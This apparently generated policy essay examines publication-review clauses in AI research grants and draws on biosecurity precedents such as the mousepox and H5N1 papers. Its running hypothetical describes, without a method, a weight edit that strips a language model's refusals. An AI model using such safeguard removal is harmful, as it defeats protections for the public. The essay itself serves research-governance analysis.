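# Conditioning AI Research Grants on Publication Review or Restricted Release

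## What it means to attach publication conditions to an AI research grant

A publication condition is a term in a grant or contract that limits when, how or to whom researchers may disclose the results of the funded work. It may require prepublication review, in which the researchers show a manuscript, code or dataset to a reviewer before making it public. Some reviewers can only advise, while others can delay or forbid release. A condition may also require restricted dissemination, which means giving the results, or their dangerous parts, to approved recipients instead of publishing them.

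A hypothetical university team has a grant to study why safety training fails, so that a language model trained to refuse dangerous requests sometimes answers them anyway. After eight months, the team finds an inexpensive way to remove the refusals by editing the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour). The edited model also scores higher on reasoning tests, for reasons the team only partly understands. A company that builds models can use the finding to recognise the weakness and start working on a repair. Someone who wants help with a crime can use it to remove a model's refusals, and a rival company might use it to improve its own model for free. The grant agreement requires the team to send the paper to the funder thirty days before submitting it anywhere.

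The team has a dual-use result, one that can be used for both good and harm. Publishing it would create an information hazard, a risk from spreading true information. The funder's options in those thirty days depend on the wording of the agreement and, more than one might expect, on the kind of funding it gave.

### Gifts, grants and contracts

Universities sort outside money into gifts, grants and contracts, partly by the publication terms attached. Under Utah State University's *Distinguishing Between Gifts, Grants, & Contracts*, a donor makes a gift without expecting an economic benefit and places no restriction on publication. A grant supports a public purpose but comes with terms, such as a budget, a period of work and reports. Under a contract, the sponsor buys something for its own direct benefit. The U.S. Code similarly requires federal agencies to use a procurement contract when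 their main purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's own use.

The team's agreement is a slightly odd grant by these standards. The University of Illinois' *Gift vs. Grant* lists "unrestricted publications" among the features of a grant, and associates proprietary review and sponsor approval with contracts. Practice varies, though. According to the University of Oregon's *Treatment of Gifts and Sponsored Projects at UO*, the university keeps full publication rights even under a contract, and the sponsor may ask for advance copies.

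If a foundation adds publication terms to a gift letter, even a single sentence about dangerous results, Utah State University has a reason to reclassify the money as a sponsored project. Reclassification brings overhead charges, detailed reporting and a different office to negotiate with, so the foundation may no longer be able to give quickly and informally.

The team's duty to show its paper comes from the grant agreement, not from any statute, and the team could have turned the money down. A large funder can still govern a field through such conditions. Bloomfield, in *The Republic of Science Grants*, describes how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) became the de facto regulator of laboratory safety in genetics without a mandate from Congress. The agency, which has a budget of $48 billion, requires institutions that take its money for genetic research to apply its safety rules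 to all such research on their premises, including privately funded work.

An AI funder should expect less reach than NIH has in biology. By Bloomfield's account, more than 80% of basic biology laboratories in the United States receive NIH money, whereas a company that pays for its own AI research can ignore a foundation's terms. Bloomfield lists incomplete jurisdiction as a lasting weakness of grantmakers as regulators, along with open-ended discretion and the risk of capture by the people they oversee.

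### From notice to veto

Publication conditions run, roughly, from weak to strong:

| Condition | What the funder may do | What happens to the team's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Read a copy before publication | The team publishes on its own schedule |
| Advisory review | Comment and recommend changes | The team waits for the comments and may then disregard them |
| Delay | Hold the paper back for a period | The full paper appears after developers have had time to repair their models |
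| Redaction | Require the team to cut certain details | The paper describes the weakness and omits the recipe |
| Release to selected recipients | Confine the results, or parts of them, to approved people | Developers and vetted researchers get the recipe; the public gets a summary or nothing |
| Veto | Forbid publication | The result stays with the team and the funder |

The order is only approximate, since a two-year delay could harm the team far more than the loss of one page. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level ladder that runs from full publication through redaction and controlled access to delay. At the last level, researchers immediately disclose that they are withholding material and why, but release it only when the risk has fallen or a defence exists, which could take a month or never happen. The length of a delay and the condition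 that ends it therefore matter more than its position in the order.

Research funders have long limited the release of some data to selected recipients to protect privacy. Since 2007, the NIH has required scientists it funds to place human genetic data on controlled servers, and committees of agency staff decide who may use the data. Bloomfield reports that the committees approved about 78% of requests in fiscal year 2023.

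A funder can also influence publication informally. The team's clause gives the funder only a right to read the paper, but if the team hopes for a second grant, a programme officer's polite doubts may work much like a veto and leave no record of a decision. Navaie's proposal partly addresses this informal discretion. A committee that includes the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would have to write down who could misuse the material and how, how much harm would follow, whether a milder measure would do, which level of restriction applies, and when to reconsider it. If any item is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction. Its members sign a public log entry, and anyone who contests the decision gets a second review by a committee with at least half new members. The procedure is demanding, and a small funder may find it hard to staff. Its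 main merit is that anyone who wants to withhold material has to justify doing so.

### What a project can release, and who gains from it

So far "the paper" has stood for everything the team has made, but a funder can choose which of those outputs to restrict. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list what an AI project can release: basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. Each helps different people. Any release most helps those who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

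The idea alone (here, that a small edit to a model's weights removes its refusals) is most useful to strong groups that had nearly found it. A detailed account of the method saves competent groups trial and error. Code helps weaker groups more, because experts can rebuild it from the paper. A dataset helps people who can train a model but cannot gather the examples. Trained weights help those who cannot afford the computation, and a finished tool helps almost anyone. The same is true for defenders, who also differ in skill and money.

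A funder therefore has to know whose misuse it is worried about. Withholding code does little to stop a rival company with good engineers once the idea is out. If the concern is petty fraud, the team could publish the idea and withhold the edited model. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that even a paper without code often leads to further work that makes the idea easier to use. They wrote before AI systems could do much of the work of turning a paper into a program, so withholding code alone probably offers less protection now than it did in 2020.

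### When safety knowledge is also capability knowledge

A funder that attaches publication conditions to a grant wants to slow capability diffusion, the spread of the ability to build or use an AI capability from those who first have it to others. It also wants safety progress, meaning advances in making AI systems behave as intended and in preventing their misuse. The conditions are hard to write because the same finding often contributes to both.

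Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of a safety technique that also improves performance. People judge a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as the foundational alignment technique, used at all the leading laboratories, and quotes OpenAI staff who adopted it to make their models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned". Helpfulness has commercial value, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out, and so does a model that does not insult customers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* calls such side effects of safety work "capability externalities". A reviewer with power over the early RLHF papers would have had no good option. Publishing them would have taught everyone to build a more useful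 product, while withholding them would have deprived safety researchers of what became their basic tool.

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, raised the same problem less directly. In April 2023 the forum post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* discussed the concern that understanding networks better readily suggests ways to improve them. It concluded that there is no general answer and that the decision has to depend on the particular finding.

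A person who wants to do harm with an AI system needs one that follows instructions reliably, and that reliability is much of what alignment research tries to produce. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, therefore argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think alignment methods without this effect are possible in principle. *Position* (2026) makes a similar argument about censorship but rejects a halt to alignment research, because badly aligned systems already do harm. The label "safety research" on a proposal is therefore a poor guide for funders to whether the results will be safe to publish.

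### The early debate on publication norms

AI researchers began to argue in earnest about restricting publication in 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over fears of misuse. Until then, machine learning had a strong norm of openness. In an October 2019 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, the law professor Crootof proposed ten factors to weigh before publication, including the size, likelihood and permanence of the harm and the benefits lost by not publishing. Crootof left open who should weigh them. The essay also described a "pretext problem", in which an organisation exaggerates a danger to justify secrecy that serves its own interests. To address this, Crootof proposed that researchers disclose what a system can do and why they are withholding parts of it, so that others can judge their reasons. Crootof also suggested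 that philanthropic grants and government contracts could depend on a thorough risk assessment, which is a milder demand than control over publication.

Shevlane and Dafoe then challenged an analogy both sides had been using, between publishing AI research and disclosing software flaws. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the maker can write a repair within weeks and send it to every user. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which cannot be repaired that way. The two researchers tentatively concluded that publication would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They did not weigh the wider benefits of open science, so they were not arguing that secrecy is better overall.

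They also rejected the common defence that someone else will publish soon anyway, and said a researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" A funder writing one clause for fifty grants has much less reason than a lone researcher to treat that question as hypothetical.

The next landmark was Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper with six recommendations for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It largely left out funding. For papers that posed a significant risk, it recommended a separate review by experts from several disciplines, who could consider redaction, staged release or access to code for vetted individuals. It also warned reviewers not to rely solely on authors' own accounts of the dangers, since authors who expect a frank answer to get their paper rejected will learn to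 understate the risks. A grant clause has the same weakness. The invented team knows more than anyone about what its edit can do, but the prospect of a thirty-day wait gives it a reason to play down the danger.

These proposals did not produce a settled practice. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a survey of 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, found that half released their source code or prompts, and 19 of those 27 acknowledged that the work was dual-use. Among the papers that withheld this material, the survey found no other concrete countermeasure.

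The argument has since moved toward both more restriction and more openness. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models could publish, because they were concerned about trade secrets. Their motive was openly commercial, but protecting trade secrets requires much the same contract language as a hazard clause. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to let each other see all AI research and then negotiate over anything that alarmed them.

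### What the evidence has to settle

The value of a publication condition depends first on whether it changes what information spreads. Another group can independently find a withheld result within a month, which undoes the veto. The result may also spread through conversation or through a student who changes jobs. And people who wanted to misuse it may have lacked the skill to do so, or been skilled enough to manage without it.

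The condition can also hinder safety work. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post about findings that companies keep to themselves, lists duplicated effort among the harms, along with the release of models that a competitor's unpublished technique would have made safer. Outside checking may suffer too. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or external test of its main claim. One person's review of ten papers is thin evidence, but it suggests that the field already gets little outside checking and would be harmed by losing more readers.

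The funder has to weigh the delay to attackers against the delay to safety researchers. If the clause in the team's grant delays both by six months, the funder gains something only if somebody uses that time to repair the models.

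## How a publication clause works, and what AI funders now require

A publication clause has to settle what triggers a review, which outputs it covers, who reviews them and by what test, how long the reviewer has, what follows if no answer comes, where the researchers can appeal, how long their duty lasts and what a breach costs. Suppose a funder worried about dual-use results writes one sentence instead:

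> The recipient will show the funder any publication that raises safety concerns thirty days before submitting it.

This loosely specifies a trigger, an output, a reviewer and a period. The general terms of the grant agreement cover everything else, whether or not they suit a publication clause. For example, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote a standard agreement for the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute, which is part of DSIT, launched the fund in 2025 with a coalition of other funders. The agreement does not provide for prepublication review, but it has rules on confidentiality, disputes, duration and repayment, which would all apply to a review clause added to it.

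### From trigger to penalty

The words "raises safety concerns" leave the team to decide whether it has to show the funder the paper. A nervous team will send everything, and a team with a deadline may decide that its paper raises no concerns. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out how RAND, a US policy research organisation, screens every project at its biosecurity centre. Each lead researcher states in writing whether the project is likely to discover a new kind of information hazard, create a new instance of a known one or make an existing one worse. A researcher who answers "yes" or "maybe" must describe who could exploit the information and how bad the harm would be. If the answer is "no" and managers agree, the first form ends there. The answer still depends on the researcher's candour and imagination,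 but the form leaves a written record even when the answer is "no".

An AI funder could add a list of results that trigger a review regardless of the team's opinion, such as a method that strips the safeguards from a publicly available model. The list would go out of date within months, so someone at the funder would have to be responsible for updating it.

"Publication" is also a poor word because researchers can release results before submitting a paper or outside one altogether. Machine-learning researchers often post a preprint, a public draft, around the time they submit to a conference or earlier, and may release the code the same day. If the clause counts back from submission, the paper can be public before the review period starts. Talks, student theses and uploaded model weights can also make results public before then. DSIT's agreement defines "Publication" as any announcement,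 comment or publicity material about the project or the department, although no later clause relies on the definition. Adding "no Publication without consent" to that agreement would cover a remark to a journalist but leave room for dispute over whether it covered the scientific paper. A safer clause would cover the first release of a result outside the project team, in whatever form.

Anyone competent to review the paper is likely to have a stake in it. The programme officer who chose the project wants it to succeed. An academic expert may be working on the same problem. Staff at an AI company could judge the hypothetical team's edit better than almost anyone, but their employer could start using it to improve its own model during the review. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the fund's backers. DSIT's agreement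 gives them no right to see papers early, but if a coalition like this added a review, it would have to decide which members take part.

RAND's procedure has a milder version of the problem, because the leaders who are responsible for a project's success also decide whether to release its results. They can choose to convene a board of internal and outside experts for a novel or severe case, but the board only advises them.

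Reviewers need a narrower test than "could this cause harm?", since nearly any result could. Atanda and colleagues look for information that someone could misuse, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat with broad consequences. That is close to the definition of DURC, the label US policy used for such life-science work until 2026. The research team then scores four questions about likelihood from 1 to 5, does the same for four questions about consequences, and averages each set. After a further adjustment, the two scores give a position on a five-by-five grid, which is divided into four risk groups:

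| Risk group | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed and publish as usual |
| Intermediate | Publish without the hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

For instance, a result that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences falls in the intermediate group, so the researchers publish it without its method.

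The grid handles unlikely catastrophes poorly. RAND took the likelihood scale from US intelligence standards and merged its seven bands into five, so the lowest score runs from nearly impossible to roughly a 20% chance. As Atanda and colleagues acknowledge, this puts a 0.01% risk in the same band as a 1% risk, even though the expected harm from the second is a hundred times greater if the outcomes are equally bad. Averaging can also hide an alarming score, because 5, 1, 1 and 1 average 2, the same as four scores of 2. For unlikely catastrophes, they recommend careful judgement and perhaps a direct estimate of expected harm. The worst fears about a single AI paper are mostly of this kind, so a funder that adopted the grid would often have to set it aside.

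RAND tried out its questions in a tabletop exercise and on some of its own projects. The paper does not report how often two reviewers reached the same score or how often the procedure missed something. It covers only information, not technologies or products, so an AI funder would need further questions for code and trained weights.

Thirty days gives a careful reviewer little time, but even that is hard to fit into a machine-learning team's schedule. The largest conferences each take submissions once a year, and many teams run experiments until the final week. A draft sent to the funder thirty days before the deadline may lack the most important result, but a team that waits until the paper is finished will miss the conference. Longer review periods, such as the 45 and 60 days in a federal contract that Stanford University fought in court, would make this worse. A funder could instead start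 the review period at the discovery, with a two-page notice of what the team has found, so that the review runs while the team is still writing.

If the funder doesn't reply within the thirty days, treating its silence as consent is probably the better default, because the funder then bears the consequences of its own delays and can hire more reviewers to prevent them. A dangerous paper could still be published in a busy month because nobody reviewed it in time, but if silence counted as refusal, one overworked reviewer could suppress a paper by neglect. The funder can keep the right to extend the period once, in writing and with reasons.

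The dispute procedure in DSIT's agreement is poorly suited to contesting a refusal. The grant manager and the project's representative first try to settle the matter. If they haven't settled it after fifteen working days, which would use up most of a thirty-day review, they pass it to a more senior contact on each side. Nobody independent rules on the dispute unless it goes to court. The procedure doesn't cover disputes over the department's right to withhold money or end the grant.

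The agreement lasts only for the funding period. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects that the Institute funds directly, so many papers would appear after a review clause had expired. Either side can also end the agreement on thirty working days' notice, so a team could leave and take its result with it. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) addresses this in its *Basic Research Grant Funding Letter* (2024) by listing the clauses that continue after the grant ends, including confidentiality. However, a duty with no end date can keep a paper unpublished long after developers have fixed the weakness it describes.

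For a serious breach, DSIT can suspend, reduce or end the grant, or demand repayment of some or all of it within thirty days. It normally gives the recipient a chance to fix the problem first. The release of a method can't be undone, so the department could presumably demand repayment immediately, but the paper would stay public. The university would have to repay the money even if a student had posted the draft. Few funders would reclaim a million pounds over a preprint that appeared two days early, so a smaller penalty is more credible, such as withholding the final instalment. The Alignment Project could usually do this because it pays monthly in arrears, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

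A clause that dealt with these faults might read like this, with the periods only as examples:

> The recipient will notify the funder within five working days if the project produces a result on the list in Annex A, or another result that could help someone cause serious harm. Until the review ends, the recipient will not release the result outside the project team in any form. A reviewer whom both parties accept, and who has no stake in a competing project or product, will reply within fifteen working days. The reviewer will state in the reply who could misuse the result, how, and what it adds to published work. If no reply arrives in time, the recipient may publish. The recipient may appeal once, to a second reviewer, who has ten working days to decide. Any restriction ends after six months unless the reviewer renews it with new reasons. These duties continue for one year after the grant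 ends. If the recipient breaches them, the funder may withhold the final payment.

It is much longer than the original sentence and still leaves the hardest work to the annex.

### Reviewing the proposal, the project or the manuscript

The improved clause is triggered by a discovery, but a funder can also look for hazards before the work begins or wait for a finished paper. RAND's procedure does all three. Researchers complete the first form with their proposal, which Atanda and colleagues expect to take under thirty minutes. The second form is more detailed and takes about an hour. It is due within eight weeks of the start or by the project's midpoint, whichever comes first. At the end of the project, before publication, researchers go through both forms again, and managers compare the new answers with the earlier ones. Since researchers can copy over much of what they wrote, the forms should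 take a team less than three hours in total.

Changes are easiest at the proposal stage. The team can choose a weaker model to experiment on or plan for secure storage, and the funder can decline the project before anyone's career depends on it. RAND's leaders may halt a project at this point even if they would otherwise have funded it. But reviewers have to guess what the research will find. The hypothetical team applied to study why safety training fails, and no reviewer could have predicted from this that a small edit would remove a model's refusals, let alone improve its reasoning. A strict review of proposals will therefore tend to stop projects that sound dangerous and approve projects whose dangers emerge only later.

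Once the work is under way, reviewers have actual research to assess, and few people know about it yet. A review on a fixed date can still miss a discovery. The team made its discovery after eight months, half a year after it would have filled in RAND's second form, so a funder also needs to hear about surprises when they happen. The Alignment Project could arrange this with little extra effort. Each project has a research sponsor, an expert at the AI Security Institute who typically holds a monthly call with the team and could ask about hazards each time. But the sponsor also advises the team, and researchers may confide less in an adviser who can delay their paper.

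A reviewer has the most evidence once the manuscript is written, but restricting the work is hardest then. A student may need the paper to graduate, colleagues have heard the talk, and the code has been copied to several machines. A reviewer who would have to hold back a year's work will lean towards approval. Some check at this stage is still necessary, because a project can produce its most worrying unexpected result in the last month. For most grants, the best arrangement is probably a short form at the proposal stage, a duty to report discoveries, and a full reading only of papers from flagged projects.

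### How many reviewers it takes

The Alignment Project's first round supported more than sixty projects. As an illustration, a hypothetical funder has sixty grants, each of which yields four papers a year, and reads all 240 manuscripts. In this example, a first reading takes six hours, one paper in ten needs another forty hours of expert work, and a full-time reviewer has 1,600 working hours a year.

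| Scenario | Manuscripts | First readings | Longer reviews | Total | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 240 | 1,440 hours | 960 hours | 2,400 hours | 1.5 |
| Output doubles | 480 | 2,880 hours | 1,920 hours | 4,800 hours | 3 |
| Output doubles and one paper in five needs a longer review | 480 | 2,880 hours | 3,840 hours | 6,720 hours | 4.2 |

A large funder can afford one and a half reviewers, but that figure is an annual average, and papers don't arrive evenly. If half of them come in during the month before a big conference deadline, the reviewers face 1,200 hours of work with only 200 available. Under a clause that treats silence as consent, most of those papers would go out unread.

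The doubling is also an assumption, but AI tools that run experiments and draft text could plausibly cause it. If the funder in the example doesn't hire anyone when that happens, the longer reviews take 1,920 of its 2,400 hours, leaving 480 hours for 480 first readings, or one hour each instead of six. Reviewers would probably start to miss things at the first reading, and a paper that passes it by mistake never gets the longer review.

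Reading papers only from flagged projects would save much of this time. Suppose the funder spends two hours checking each of the sixty projects partway through, flags twelve, reads their 48 papers, and gives 24 of those the longer review. In the starting case, the total falls to 1,368 hours, which is less than one full-time reviewer's work. But this catches dangerous papers only if they come from flagged projects, and the hypothetical team's project might not have been flagged. AI tools could also shorten the first reading, if the funder knew roughly how often they miss a hazardous result.

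### What AI funders now require

No major AI safety funder's publicly known standard terms include a clause like the improved one above. In August 2025, applicants to the Alignment Project, which awarded over £27 million in its first round, asked twice whether they would need approval to publish. The AI Security Institute replied that restrictions would be decided case by case, depending on the funding source and the type of project. It told applicants to clarify any requirements with their funder before releasing results, and warned that projects backed by venture capital might face further conditions on commercial or sensitive information. It also told applicants who "anticipate needing to publish results", as nearly all academics do, to speak to their research sponsor.

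An applicant could not learn from these answers who would decide, on what grounds or how quickly. DSIT's agreement for projects it funds itself is more permissive than the answers suggest. It treats publishing results as a legitimate research cost and gives the recipient the rights to whatever the project produces. The recipient must keep the department's confidential information secret, but a result the team reached by itself would not normally belong to the department. Joint work is less clear, because the definition of confidential information includes anything the parties develop during the project. If a government sponsor supplied the key idea, the department might have a claim to keep the result secret.

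DSIT also receives an irrevocable licence to use the project's material, including by publishing it, to support other projects. If the hypothetical team held this grant, it could publish its recipe, and so could the department if that would support another project. Neither would have a specific duty to check whether anyone could misuse the recipe.

The department could still put pressure on the team. It reviews the grant every month, may alter the project by written notice, and can treat conduct that brings the department into disrepute as a default. The recipient must report anything that could damage the department's reputation. A worried official could use those powers to hold back a paper without having to meet a stated test or time limit.

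The agreement's definitions closely resemble those in the UK Government's *Model Grant Funding Agreement*, a general form for public grants, so the absence of a hazard clause probably comes from the template and may not reflect any decision about AI. Other members of the coalition may use their own agreements. Under the AI Security Institute's guidance, successful applicants have two weeks to review, sign and return whichever agreement they receive, which gives a university lawyer little time to negotiate publication terms. There may be no second round in which to improve those terms, because the Institute has closed applications and considers a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

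The Institute tells applicants even less about the terms of its smaller schemes. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the Institute offers between £50,000 and £200,000 per project through the Challenge Fund, expects progress reports and regular meetings, and leaves the detailed terms to the grant agreement. The same page gives no publication terms for the Systemic AI Safety Grants, which support twenty projects on risks from AI across society. The Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, ran that scheme with two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, according to its *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024).

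ARIA's basic research letter is most explicit about protecting the researchers. Agency staff may visit a laboratory and learn about unpublished results, but they must treat what they learn as the recipient's confidential information, with exceptions such as disclosures required by law. Recipients must take account of government guidance on research security, and must consider risks to public safety if the project could interact with the public. These duties might lead a careful team to pause over a hazardous result, but they don't specify a reviewer or a test. By contrast, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* calls for applicants to one track of the agency's AI programme to build open-source tools for AI agents, so release is part of what the agency is paying for.

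The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has long expected the researchers it funds to publish significant findings promptly. DARPA, the US military's research agency, decides before a project starts whether it counts as fundamental research. University teams doing fundamental research can usually publish freely, while other work generally needs DARPA's permission before release. DARPA applicants can find out early which rules will apply, but applicants to the Alignment Project could not tell from its answers.

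Private funders are the hardest to compare. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies set up with philanthropic partners, do not appear to have made their standard publication terms public, so applicants may not know the terms until they see the agreement. RAND's biosecurity procedure offers a little evidence about Coefficient Giving. Atanda and colleagues developed it partly with Open Philanthropy gifts for research at RAND's discretion, and RAND states that its donors have no influence over findings. One case can't establish a general policy, but here the funder left the decision about publication to the researchers.

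### The funder as regulator

A case-by-case policy relies on researchers trusting the funder's judgement. Bloomfield's study of NIH gives some grounds for that trust. Scientists staff and lead the agency, so it understands the work it oversees. It can also test a rule in its grant terms and revise it without waiting for legislators. In 2018 a National Academies report criticised federal science funders for failing to act against sexual harassment, and over the next two years NIH issued a series of new reporting requirements. Congress did not give it explicit authority to demand such information until 2022. An AI funder could revise its list of hazardous results just as quickly.

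The NIH's prestige extends its influence beyond the research it funds. According to Bloomfield, companies and foreign agencies have adopted NIH policies that did not bind them, and Congress has made some of those policies law. A new AI funder has no comparable reputation, and a team that dislikes its publication clause can look for money elsewhere.

Funders get their expertise from working closely with scientists, but that closeness also makes them reluctant to enforce rules. NIH has removed about 170 lead researchers from grants since 2018, after looking into more than 1,000 allegations of harassment or discrimination. Yet when it receives an allegation, it asks the researcher's own institution to investigate. A publication clause would depend on the same kind of self-reporting, and outsiders would be even less likely to complain because only the team may know what it has found.

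Bloomfield concludes that grantmakers are good at recognising promising projects but weak at oversight when the interests of researchers and the public diverge. Those interests often diverge over publication, because the researchers, their university and the funder all gain from a striking paper. Bloomfield would let NIH keep choosing which research to fund, but would give oversight to an agency more focused on enforcement where errors are hard to spot or have dire consequences. The argument is persuasive, but the article is an early draft that only outlines its evidence on NIH's enforcement record.

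Wide discretion can also make a funder unpredictable. In early 2025 NIH began to require everyone who requested its controlled genetic data to certify that they knew of no significant potential for the research to harm the donors, their communities or US national security. It applied this requirement even to data from donors whose consent contained no such limit. Some years earlier, a geneticist had complained to the agency that a change in a committee's membership had led it to suddenly refuse several requests it had previously approved. An AI team that plans a three-year project around a case-by-case promise also risks a change in the rules or reviewers before it finishes.

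A change of political leadership could alter the promise further. In May 2026 the US Office of Management and Budget proposed new rules for all federal grants, including those for science. Ginexi (2026), a former NIH programme official and committed opponent of the proposal, objects in *My Public Comment on Proposed OMB Rule* that the rules would replace peer review with a political approval process. Others may read them differently. Still, if a clause lets the funder hold back anything that "raises safety concerns", a political appointee could use it to block a paper that is merely embarrassing.

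## How biology reviews dangerous results before publication

American biologists have worked under this kind of discretion for more than twenty years. Federal agencies fund much of the research on dangerous microbes, and since 2012 they have attached conditions about misuse to that funding. In the best-known case, just before the agencies introduced those conditions, the US government asked two journals to remove the methods from finished papers on bird flu. The journals were willing to consider it, but three months later the government's advisers changed their minds.

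### From mousepox to an advisory board

In early 2001, a group of Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed mice vaccinated against it. They were trying to develop a contagious contraceptive for mice, which periodically overrun Australian farms, and had added a gene to the virus to provoke a stronger immune reaction. The altered virus instead suppressed part of the immune system. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and according to Bloomfield, one scientist likened the paper to a blueprint for weaponising smallpox. Like the hypothetical AI team, the researchers had proposed a fairly harmless project and got a dangerous result.

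US officials were already worried, according to Bloomfield, partly because they had learned that the Soviet Union had run a large, illegal biological weapons programme into the 1990s. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, began planning a study of the risks in the summer of 2001. The 11 September attacks and a series of letters containing anthrax came before the study committee first met.

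Journal editors responded first, in February 2003, when a group of editors and scientists published a joint "Statement on Scientific Publication and Security". They accepted that a paper's potential harm may sometimes outweigh its benefit in an editor's judgment, and that such a paper should be changed or rejected. They also insisted that papers include enough detail for others to repeat the work. These commitments conflict when an experiment is dangerous, because the details colleagues need to check it also let others copy it. The editors also acknowledged that scientists share results through seminars, meetings and online postings, which no editor controls, and the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) repeats this point.

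The Academies' committee, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published its report in 2004. It listed seven kinds of experiment that experts should review before anyone carries them out:

- making a vaccine ineffective
- making a microbe resistant to useful drugs
- making a microbe more virulent, or a harmless one harmful
- making a microbe spread more easily
- changing which species it can infect
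- helping it escape diagnosis or detection
- turning a microbe or toxin into a weapon

The mousepox work belongs under the first heading. The Fink committee wanted existing laboratory-safety committees to review such experiments at the planning stage, and it left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. It also proposed a national advisory board, which the government created in 2004 as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Under its charter, summarised in NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the board has up to 25 voting members, with expertise ranging from microbiology to law enforcement and scientific publishing, and it takes up questions at the government's request. The board can't prevent a paper from being published. According to the National Academies, it had reviewed six manuscripts by 2017.

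One early dispute was over purely theoretical work, a 2005 model by two researchers of how botulinum toxin could spread through the US milk supply. Health officials asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish the model, and the journal delayed the paper, heard their objections and then published it. Michael Imperiale and David Relman, two microbiologists who later advised the National Academies on the subject, considered the case especially important because people who do theoretical work of this kind seldom deal with safety committees and may not know that biosecurity rules exist. Most AI researchers also have little contact with these committees and may not know about the rules.

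The National Academies also report that some people believe later technical information made the mousepox and botulinum papers look less useful for misuse than they had first seemed, and that nobody would have learned this if the papers had not reached a wide technical audience. This is a fair point in favour of openness, but it depends on luck, because publication can also reveal to a wide audience that a paper is more dangerous than it seemed.

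### The two bird flu papers

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Flu researchers disagreed about whether it could evolve to spread that way. NIH funded two groups that tried to find out.

Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered an H5N1 virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it spread through the air. Researchers use ferrets because flu behaves in them much as it does in people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison made a hybrid virus with a surface protein from H5N1 and the remaining genes from the 2009 pandemic flu. It also spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier described the Rotterdam results at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent a paper to *Science*. Kawaoka's group sent theirs to *Nature*.

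NIH had reviewed and funded both projects, but the biosecurity review began only after the papers were written. That autumn the government asked the NSABB to review them. In December the board recommended, without dissent, that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government passed this on as a request because it had no power to order cuts to unclassified work. The journals held the papers back but wanted a way to get the missing details to people with a good reason to see them, such as public health laboratories that track flu in poultry.

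The government never produced a system for sharing the methods only with trusted laboratories. Philip Campbell, then editor of *Nature*, later told the National Academies that this was difficult because somebody has to hold the data, somebody has to set the criteria for seeing it, and any university or public health laboratory that receives it has to keep it confidential. Export controls added a legal risk. US rules exempt research that scientists are free to publish, so researchers who voluntarily accept limits on communication can lose the exemption. An agreement to restrict the methods to trusted laboratories could therefore have made it harder to send them to such laboratories abroad.

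In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, tried to gain time by announcing a voluntary sixty-day pause on such experiments. The pause lasted about a year. In February the World Health Organization gathered a small group, many of them flu specialists, who favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

At the end of March the NSABB met again to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and twelve to six to support full publication of Fouchier's. The revised text made it clearer that the ferrets that had caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. The board had also heard more about the benefits, chiefly that laboratories could look for the same mutations in wild viruses, and it no longer thought the papers would immediately enable misuse. It also mattered that there was no working channel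 for sharing the details, which left full publication or none as the practical choices. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

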